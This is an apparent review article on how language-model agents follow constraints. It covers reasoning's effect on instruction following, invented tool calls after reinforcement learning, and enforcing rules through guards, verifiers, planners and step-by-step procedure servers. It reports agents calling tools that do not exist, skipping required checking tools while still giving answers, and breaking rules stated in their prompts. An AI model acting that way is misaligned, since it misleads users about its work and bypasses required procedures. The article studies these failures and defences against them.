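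| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, chain of thought | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |

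The chain-of-thought prompt lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of 14 models. Reasoning that models learned in training did much less harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% with its reasoning mode on. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

Reasoning helped with some constraints. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to repeat the request and then invent a name for a fashion company, it left out the repetition when it answered directly but included it after reasoning. In other cases the reasoning focused on the content, and the answer then exceeded a word limit or added an English explanation to a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

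Li and colleagues think that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraints. In a transformer, each new token distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens before it. They averaged the weight on the set C of prompt tokens that state constraints,

α_t = (1/|C|) Σ_{j∈C} a_{t,j},

where a_{t,j} is the weight that answer token t gives to prompt token j. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this average was usually lower after reasoning.

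Some of that drop in attention happens automatically as the context grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each would get 0.005, and after a 600-token trace each would get 0.00125, even if the trace had restated every constraint. Better evidence is that attention fell further in the cases where reasoning led to more violations. Still, that is a correlation in one very small model, and the length of the reasoning didn't predict how well models complied.

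One remedy was a classifier, trained separately for each model, that predicts whether reasoning will help with a given prompt. It raised Llama 3 8B's IFEval score from 59.0% with reasoning to 69.7%, but the model scored 75.2% without reasoning. Ten of the 13 models in the paper's table scored higher without reasoning than with the classifier, though the classifier's scores come from only half of the prompts.

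Having the model review its finished answer did better on IFEval. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1%, both higher than without reasoning. But the review made weaker models worse and lowered most scores on ComplexBench. For the stronger models, reasoning about the constraints seems to have helped more than reasoning about the content.

### Calling tools that don't exist

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model declines when it can't do what a user asks. They wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether the reply invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

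They then trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on tool-use problems, once with reasoning before each call and once without:

| Training | Invalid calls, no tools | Invalid calls, irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| With reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

A success rate on solvable tasks would have shown only that this model improved after training with reasoning. Its score on a separate test of multi-turn tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, but its IFEval score fell from 62.4% to 59.8%, and it invented a tool in nine out of ten cases where it had none.

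Yin and colleagues conclude that the invented calls are associated with the reasoning itself more than with reinforcement learning in general. But the model trained without reasoning also learned much less of the task, so it may have had less chance to pick up a habit of calling tools. Training on maths problems without tools also increased invalid calls, which is harder to explain by such a habit.

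The extreme figures come from one small model trained with one method, and switching reasoning on in a finished model had a much smaller effect. With no tools available, the rate of invented calls rose from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B, or 4 and 11 more cases out of 296. With an irrelevant tool available, Qwen3-8B's rate rose more, from 36.2% to 56.8%.

Instructing the trained model to use only the tools provided lowered its rate of invented calls only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad replies lowered the rate to 55.8% but also cut the task score from 0.45 to 0.34.

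### Reflection without decomposition

A model can also reason at length in the wrong way. In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted Qwen3-8B's reasoning into breaking the task down, reconsidering, checking and deducing. When a user made a series of requests that needed several tools, the model reconsidered a great deal but hardly broke the task down, a pattern they call "lazy reasoning". Giving the model a manual breakdown of the task improved its results, which suggests that the lack of one was a cause of the failures.

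Their training method has two stages. First, the model splits a task into subtasks with the help of a known solution, solves them one at a time, and learns from the combined record. This needs no stronger model as a teacher. Reinforcement learning follows, and here the first stage creates a problem. The algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and gives attempt i the advantage

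A_i = (R_i − mean(R))/std(R),

where R is the reward. After the first stage, the attempts were so alike that their rewards hardly differed and the model had little to learn from. When the advantage vanishes, D-CORE replaces it with a small bonus for tokens about which the model was uncertain, as these tend to occur where it reconsiders.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Multi-turn tool use | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
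| None | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| Decomposition only | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| Decomposition, then ordinary GRPO | 67.4% | 45.2% |
| Decomposition, then GRPO with the bonus | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Most of the improvement on multi-turn tool use came from learning to decompose tasks. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at multi-turn tool use without that training stage and better after it. The bonus had mixed effects. Lazy reasoning fell from 45% to 6% of errors on multi-turn tasks.

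Xu and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models recognised irrelevant tools better with reasoning on than off, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found. The prompts may explain the difference. Yin and colleagues prompted reasoning models that had an irrelevant tool to think and then "conduct function calling", which pushes them towards a call even when declining is right.

### Reasoning only at some turns

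Reasoning from one turn can also guide the next few actions. If an agent has decided to fetch a thermometer from the kitchen, it may not need to think again before opening the kitchen door. Cheng and colleagues built a training method called RACE on this idea. It takes a record of a successful run and tests, turn by turn, whether the reasoning can go. For an action a with M tokens and a context h, they compute the average log-probability

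ℓ(a | h) = (1/M) Σ_m log π(a_m | h, a_1, …, a_{m−1}).

The method removes a piece of reasoning if deleting it lowers this value by no more than a set threshold for the current action and every later one. The model first learns from the shortened records. Reinforcement learning then rewards success and teaches the model to skip reasoning at the turns where the test marks it as unnecessary.

For Qwen3.5-9B, Cheng and colleagues compared RACE with the same kind of training on full reasoning:

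| Benchmark | Success, full reasoning | Success, RACE | Fewer reasoning tokens | Turns without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% | 73.3% | 32% | 70% |
| WebShop | 52.0% | 53.4% | 80% | 56% |
| AppWorld | 65.3% | 65.1% | 46% | 52% |
| DeepSearch | 35.8% | 35.0% | 62% | 6% |

Much of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary for success on these tasks. On ScienceWorld and AppWorld, where the agent has to track a lot of state, reinforcement learning made the model reason at fewer turns but for longer each time.

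The study doesn't count constraint violations, and its deletion test uses recorded runs in which the observations are already fixed. Skipping reasoning on a turn is riskier when something may have changed since the agent last reasoned, as with the outdated notes in the lock experiment.

### When to expect a benefit

Reasoning helped most when the right action depended on something the agent could work out from information it already had, such as whether a file was locked. It helped less, or did harm, when the model could easily follow the instruction without reasoning, as with a ban on commas. An agent that lacks a fact needs to find it before reasoning further. If training rewards a model for solving problems but never for declining, better reasoning may come with more attempts to use tools that don't exist. These conditions come from comparing separate studies, and no single experiment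 has varied them all.

The most alarming numbers are the oldest. The drops in instruction following were measured on models such as Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 2025 they were already slight for models with built-in reasoning. The 90.2% rate of invented calls comes from a model with 7 billion parameters, and the overthinking study predates GPT-5. OccuBench found gains from higher effort in newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but later models have since overtaken these too.

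Unnecessary tool calls have persisted longer. On tasks that Li and colleagues designed to need no tool, GPT-5.5 correctly judged that none was necessary 68% of the time, but it refrained from calling one only 33% of the time. The studies of reasoning effort in newer models report success or cost but don't count broken constraints separately, so they can't show whether agents that reason more also break fewer rules.

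## Stating a constraint and enforcing it

An agent that reasons about a locked file is less likely to move it, but the agent can still issue the command. A guard that checks the lock prevents the move regardless of the agent's reasoning.

Let π(a | h) be the probability that a model picks action a after history h. Writing a rule into the prompt changes h. That may make a forbidden action much less likely, but it almost never makes the probability zero. A guard is a function G(h, a) that equals 1 if the rules allow the action and 0 if they don't. If the software applies the guard before the choice, the probabilities become

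π_G(a | h) = π(a | h) · G(h, a) / Σ_b π(b | h) · G(h, b).

Enforcing a constraint sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The difference between enforcing a rule and only stating it in the prompt grows with the length of the task. Even if a rule in the prompt cuts the chance of a forbidden command to 2% per decision, an agent that makes 50 independent decisions has about a 64% chance of breaking the rule at least once.

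### Masking tokens and scoring skills

In constrained decoding, a program masks the model's options at each token, giving zero probability to any continuation that can't lead to an allowed output. This works well for format constraints, such as preventing the model from naming a tool that isn't on a list. Preconditions are harder to enforce because they depend on the current state. A program that only checks for valid block names will allow "pick up A" even when B is on A, unless it also tracks where the blocks are.

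Masking one token at a time can also distort the choice of action. Suppose B is on A and C is clear. Without masking, the model starts with "pick up" 90% of the time and writes "unstack B from A" the other 10%. After "pick up", it writes A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. If the program masks whole actions, it removes "pick up A", and the agent unstacks B with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 92%. If the program masks tokens, "pick up" is still a legal start, so the agent begins that way 90% of the time and then has to pick up C, which is legal but useless.

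SayCan, a robot system that Google researchers introduced in 2022, scores skills instead of masking them. The language model estimates how useful each of the robot's skills would be for the user's request, and a separately trained function estimates the chance that the skill would succeed in the current state. The robot multiplies the two estimates and picks the skill with the highest score. Suppose a user wants a sponge and none is in reach. "Pick up the sponge" might get 0.6 for usefulness and 0.05 for success, so its score is 0.03. "Find a sponge" might get 0.3 and 0.9, so its score is 0.27 and the robot picks it.

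*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes SayCan as filtering the model's suggestions, but SayCan multiplies the model's probability for each action by an estimate of success, which can lower an impossible action's score without ruling it out. If the language model had given 0.95 to picking up the sponge and 0.02 to finding one, the scores would be 0.048 and 0.018, and the robot would reach for a sponge that isn't there. The success estimate also covers only whether the robot can do something, not whether it may, so it could be high for throwing away somebody's medicine.

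### Sending a plan back

LLM-Modulo, the system that Kambhampati and colleagues propose, checks whole plans. A language model writes a plan and a set of critics tests it. Some critics, such as VAL for PDDL tasks, check correctness. Others judge style and may themselves be language models. If a correctness critic finds an error, a controller puts the criticism into the next prompt and the model tries again. The system returns a plan only when every correctness critic accepts it.

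The loop is therefore sound, meaning any plan it returns is valid according to the critics' model of the task. It isn't complete, because the language model may never propose a valid plan. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the share of problems solved rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the model rarely proposed a plan that passed VAL's checks.

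The claim in the paper's title is based on results from models such as GPT-4, and results from Gemini 3.1 Pro have since contradicted it. There is still good reason to use the loop, because Gemini failed on about a third of its planning tasks, and with VAL in a loop, each bad plan would lead to a rejection or another attempt.

### When the model is its own critic

Someone has to write the model of the task that VAL checks against. Letting the language model criticise its own plans would be easier. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4's self-criticism on 100 problems of each of four kinds. Two of the kinds were the Game of 24, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, in which it colours a network so that no two connected points match.

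| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Sound verifier names the first error | Sound verifier, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

In the last column, GPT-4 gets the same prompt every time with no criticism, and the verifier keeps the first correct answer. Self-criticism lowered the score on three tasks because GPT-4 rejected correct answers, including 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery plans.

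In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 85% of valid plans and 19% of invalid ones. Let q be the chance that a new plan is valid, r the chance that the critic accepts a valid plan, and f the chance that it accepts an invalid one. The share of accepted plans that are valid is

qr / (qr + (1 − q)f).

With q = 0.4, this gives about 75%. A sound verifier has f = 0, so every plan it accepts is valid. If r = f, the formula reduces to q and the criticism adds nothing. A model may come close to r = f on the problems it gets wrong, because a model that lost track of block B while writing the plan may lose track of it again while checking. This could explain why the loop reached only 55%. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports almost the same Blocksworld figures, 55% with a language model as critic and 88% with VAL, and attributes the gap mostly to invalid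 plans that the critic accepted.

Stechly and colleagues also concluded that the amount of detail in the feedback made very little difference, but their Blocksworld results don't fit that conclusion. Naming the first error gave 87%, while saying only that the plan was wrong gave 60%, which is less than GPT-4 got from fresh attempts.

Self-critique works much better when the model checks its plan one action at a time. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro had to look up each action's preconditions in the domain file, check them, and write out the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model criticised each plan five times and took a vote. With a validator as the critic instead, accuracy was 91.5%.

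Most of this improvement comes from the instructions. On problems with up to seven blocks, the step-by-step critic raised accuracy from 55.7% on the first attempt to 79.5%. Accuracy reached 74.4% without the domain file, 64.0% without the domain file or the three steps, and 57.5% when the only instruction was to check the plan by chain of thought. The step-by-step critic works out the state after every action, which the model may not have done when it wrote the plan. A critic that only rereads the plan gets little new information. The Critic agent that failed to help GPT-4o online had the same problem because it couldn't query the state.

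So the 2024 finding that self-criticism harms planning was partly due to the prompt. But the method doesn't make the model a sound verifier. On one test set with three to seven blocks, the model reached 79.5% with this method and 92.7% with a validator. Its most common error was accepting invalid plans. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

### Training against a verifier

A verifier can also be used only during training. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) trains a model in two phases and does not check its plans at test time. The model first studies correct and deliberately broken plans, with explanations of why each action works or fails. It then writes its own plans as chains of states and actions, VAL checks every step, and the results become training data for the next round. One update improves the individual steps, and another improves the final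 plan.

| Llama-3-8B | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Both phases, VAL says only valid or invalid | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both phases, VAL explains the error | 94% | 64% | 79% |

Training on precondition checks surprisingly did much for a model with 8 billion parameters, although worked examples of such checks in a prompt had done little for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Verma and colleagues suggest that the skill is general across domains, but they tested only three, two of which have the same rules under different names. The training also makes valid plans more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Six of the model's 100 Blocksworld plans and 36 of its Mystery plans still failed, and a user without VAL would need another way to identify them. Running VAL on the finished plans as well would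 take very little computation.

No VAL exists for a household robot that sees through a camera. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to serve as the verifier instead. At each step, their system samples 16 candidate actions with reasoning, has the verifier judge each one five times, and carries out the action with the best average. When the verifier was an untrained copy of the 3-billion-parameter model behind the agent, the success rate was 64%, about the same as the 65% without a verifier. With the trained verifier, it rose to 71%. On a second benchmark, the success rate was 44% both without a verifier and with the untrained one, and 49% with the trained one.

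The difference comes from the training data. The verifier was trained on successful runs that OpenAI's o3 had rewritten to include mistakes, such as trying to pick up a tennis racket before finding it, along with o3's explanation of each mistake. The agent was trained only on successful runs. The verifier even helped a model more than 20 times its size, raising that model's success rate from 30% to 38%.

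The verifier ranks the 16 candidates but cannot block all of them, so the robot carries out the best-rated one even if every rating is low. The verifier also did as well on the first benchmark when it had only the agent's written description of the scene and no camera image. If the agent misreads the scene, the verifier might therefore approve the mistake.

### Handing the search to a planner

A classical planner goes further than a verifier, since it finds the plan itself and considers only applicable actions. The language model then has to describe the task. LLM+P, an early example, has the model translate a problem from English into PDDL and passes the result to a planner. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM+P needs an existing domain file and an example. The preconditions are therefore right from the start, and the model supplies only the objects, the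 initial state and the goal.

PDDLCoder writes the domain file too, from an English description that leaves out the preconditions and effects. The agent creates and edits files, VAL rejects edits with syntax errors, and the planner Fast Downward tries to find a plan. A second call to the language model, which is given the plan and the English description but not the PDDL, looks for steps that make no sense. The agent can use these tools in any order for up to 50 rounds.

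With DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder produced valid plans for 89.6% of 106 problems in four domains, compared with 74.5% for chain-of-thought prompting. Laule and colleagues ran each method once. The Satellite domain accounted for 14 of the 16 additional problems that PDDLCoder solved. Chain of thought did slightly better on moving rings between pegs, but it failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, where the planner has a clear advantage.

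Like VAL, the planner applies only the rules in the file it receives. In the ring domain, a model may omit the rule that a ring can't move while another ring is on top of it. The planner then returns a plan that is valid in PDDL but impossible to carry out on the pegs. Without the second call, which checks the plan, success fell from 93.3% to 40% in this domain and by 20.8 points overall. The same model was useful for this check because it compared the plan with a different description of the task, which still contained the information missing from the PDDL.

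PDDLCoder also needs a model that can write PDDL. Llama 4 Scout produced files with valid syntax for only 7 of the 106 problems.

### Releasing one step at a time

Many constraints on business agents are procedural. A bank may require certain checks before it accepts a company as a customer, even if the agent could guess the right answer without them. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) compared putting the whole procedure in the agent's prompt with having a server release one step, wait for the model to report a result, and then release the next.

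The study covered 15,475 trials with four open-weight models. On the task of checking business customers, 31–49% of the correct answers from agents with the full text came from runs that used none of the required checking tools. An ordinary accuracy score counts these as successes. An agent "followed the procedure" if it called at least half of the expected tools. Across 12 procedures, the server changed the results as follows.

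| Model | Followed, full text | Followed, one step at a time | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 |

The gain for Ministral could be due to chance, but the three losses are statistically significant. A model that receives one step at a time can't plan for later steps, and scores on two procedures with many branches fell by 14 and 22 points on average. Step-by-step delivery also cost two to three times as much.

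The threshold of half the tools is generous. When an agent has to call every expected tool, the server lowered GLM 5's score from 87% to 84% and Kimi's from 89% to 83%. Schabert and Peters point out that the benchmark doesn't list which tools each case needs, so the strict figures are uncertain too. The server controls the order in which the model sees its instructions, but it moves on when the model reports that a step is done, whereas a guard would check the action itself.

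### MetaAct: turning failures into guards

Writing guards by hand takes work, and the author has to foresee the failures. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to derive guards from an agent's logs. Its main example comes from ScienceWorld, the text game about school science. In tasks that use a thermometer, the agent has to focus on the thermometer before it focuses on the substance it is testing. Reversing the order can end the episode immediately.

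The language model doesn't write the guard's code. It fills in a form with a type of rule, the details and a message for the agent, and a fixed compiler turns the form into a program. There are six types of rule. The thermometer rule is an ordering rule, and other types block an action that has just had no effect or a return to a place the agent has already visited. If Σ is the set of rules in force and A(h_t) the set of actions that the environment offers at step t, the agent may choose only from the admissible set

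A_Σ(h_t) = {a ∈ A(h_t) : G_Σ(h_t, a) = 1}.

Suppose the game offers "focus on thermometer", "focus on substance" and "look around". At the start, the guard returns 0 for "focus on substance", so the admissible set contains only the other two actions. Once the agent has focused on the thermometer, the set contains all three. If the agent writes its commands freely instead of choosing from a list, the guard rejects an inadmissible command and returns the message.

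A bad guard could block the right action, so each candidate first has to pass a test on old logs. Because a guard is an ordinary program, the system can run it over a recorded episode and see which actions it would have blocked, without calling the language model or the game again. Zhao and colleagues accept a guard if it meets three conditions:

- It blocks at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs.
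- It blocks no more than 15% of the actions that changed something, counting successful runs and the better failed ones.
- It blocks no more than 10% of the actions in successful runs.

If a guard fails, the language model gets the specific actions that the guard wrongly blocked or missed and tries again, up to three rounds in all. The system can also combine rules from different rounds. The model needs examples of successful runs as well as failed ones. In an early attempt on the shopping benchmark WebShop, the model was given only failed runs, and its guard interfered with 61.4% of the successful runs.

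On logs not used in the selection, harmful blocking was 6.5% for accepted guards and 23.1% for rejected ones. Replay shows which recorded actions a guard would have stopped, but not what the agent would have done next.

### The matched comparison

Zhao and colleagues then gave agents built on DeepSeek-V4-flash the same rules in two forms, either as text in the prompt or as guards. The evidence behind the rules, the test episodes and the action budget were the same. These are the shares of episodes with at least one violation, and the changes in a task score out of 100:

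| | ScienceWorld violations | ScienceWorld score | WebShop violations | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 70% | – | 40% | – |
| Rule in the prompt | 70% | −0.2 | 39% | +0.1 to +3.3 |
| Rule as a guard | 0% | +10.1 | 1% | +8.0 |

The range for WebShop covers two versions of the prompt, one that let the agent discard lessons and one that didn't. Neither gain is distinguishable from zero.

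A guard both blocks an action and explains why, so a further test on ScienceWorld with GPT-4.1-mini measured the two effects separately. Sending the message after a violation, without blocking anything, helped the agent find better actions and raised the score by 5.7 points, but it didn't stop the violations. Masking the forbidden actions stopped the violations completely. Using masking and messages together gave the largest gain in score, 8.6 points.

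### How much the comparison proves

The rules behind the 70% came from this agent's own failures, so the figure is not a general rate at which agents break rules they have been told. If the agent already obeyed a rule, the logs would contain no failure, and the system would never write the rule down. In one evaluation, the system produced rules for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types. Agents can follow a stated rule quite well elsewhere. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, it rarely touched a locked file, even though only the prompt protected the file.

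Even without the added rule, the agent wrote itself lessons from its failures, about 0.8 per ScienceWorld episode. The comparison therefore shows that adding the rule made no difference to an agent that already kept notes.

The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same guard that blocked them, so no action the guard allowed could count as a violation. The count also covered only the rules about focusing. With all the rules included, there were 78 violations in the audit of the guarded runs, all of them for repeatedly looking around. In a separate test over three sets of runs, the full system had a violation rate of 16.7%, perhaps because that test covered more kinds of rule.

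The comparison between no rule and a rule in the prompt doesn't have this problem, since neither agent had a guard. The task scores are also measured independently of the guard, and they are the best evidence that guards help. The guard's gain over the prompt also appeared with GPT-4.1-mini (13.8 points), but with Qwen3-8B it was 5.8 points and could be due to chance.

A broader comparison with other systems gives more reason for caution. AgentSpec enforces rules that a language model writes in advance, and OntoGuard checks actions against knowledge extracted from demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues ran both with the same underlying model, along with two agents that had no guard:

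| Success rate | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without thoughts | 79.9% | 16.7% | 61.7% | 18.0% |
| ReAct | 85.1% | 5.0% | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| AgentSpec | 33.6% | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| OntoGuard | 29.9% | 6.7% | 78.3% | 4.0% |
| MetaAct | 95.5% | 36.7% | 95.0% | 27.0% |

AgentSpec did worse than the agent without thoughts in all four environments, and OntoGuard did worse in three. AgentSpec also did worse than ReAct in three environments, and OntoGuard in two. The developers of a competing system ran these tests, and AgentSpec and OntoGuard might do better in the settings they were built for. Still, the results are evidence that a guard can be worse than no guard.

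Guards don't account for all of MetaAct's lead in this table. It scored 10 points above ReAct on ALFWorld even though it produced no rules there, since the agent failed too rarely to learn any. Other parts of the agent must account for that gain. The matched comparison holds those parts constant, so its gains of 8 to 10 points are a better estimate of what the guards contribute.

### What enforcement cannot do

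A guard can enforce only the constraints that a person or program has written down. MetaAct's six types of rule can express an order of actions or a ban on repetition, but not a requirement that an agent keep a customer's address out of an email. Even within those types, turning a description of a failure into a working rule is hard. Of the rules that failed the test on old logs, 71% blocked nothing in the failed runs they were meant to prevent. For a chemistry task about mixing substances, this happened in all five attempts to generate rules.

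Blocking a bad action doesn't ensure that the agent will find a good one. When a MetaAct guard stopped an action, the agent received the exact rule and had two more tries. It found an allowed action in 52 of 59 cases on WebShop, but in only 60 of 171 on ScienceWorld. That helps explain why MetaAct still failed almost two-thirds of its ScienceWorld episodes. A mask redistributes the forbidden action's probability among the remaining actions. If the model gave the forbidden action 95%, the choice now depends on how it divided the other 5%, and that division may be close to random.

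Enforcing a procedure also enforces any mistakes in it. In pilot runs by Schabert and Peters, a customer service procedure had the agent consider escalating a case before checking whether it was already resolved. Agents that received one step at a time scored 14 points lower than agents that could read the whole procedure. The log of each step made the fault easy to find, and swapping the two questions reduced the gap to 4 points. But the server had enforced the wrong order without any sign of a problem, and the fault was discovered only because the benchmark had correct answers to compare with.
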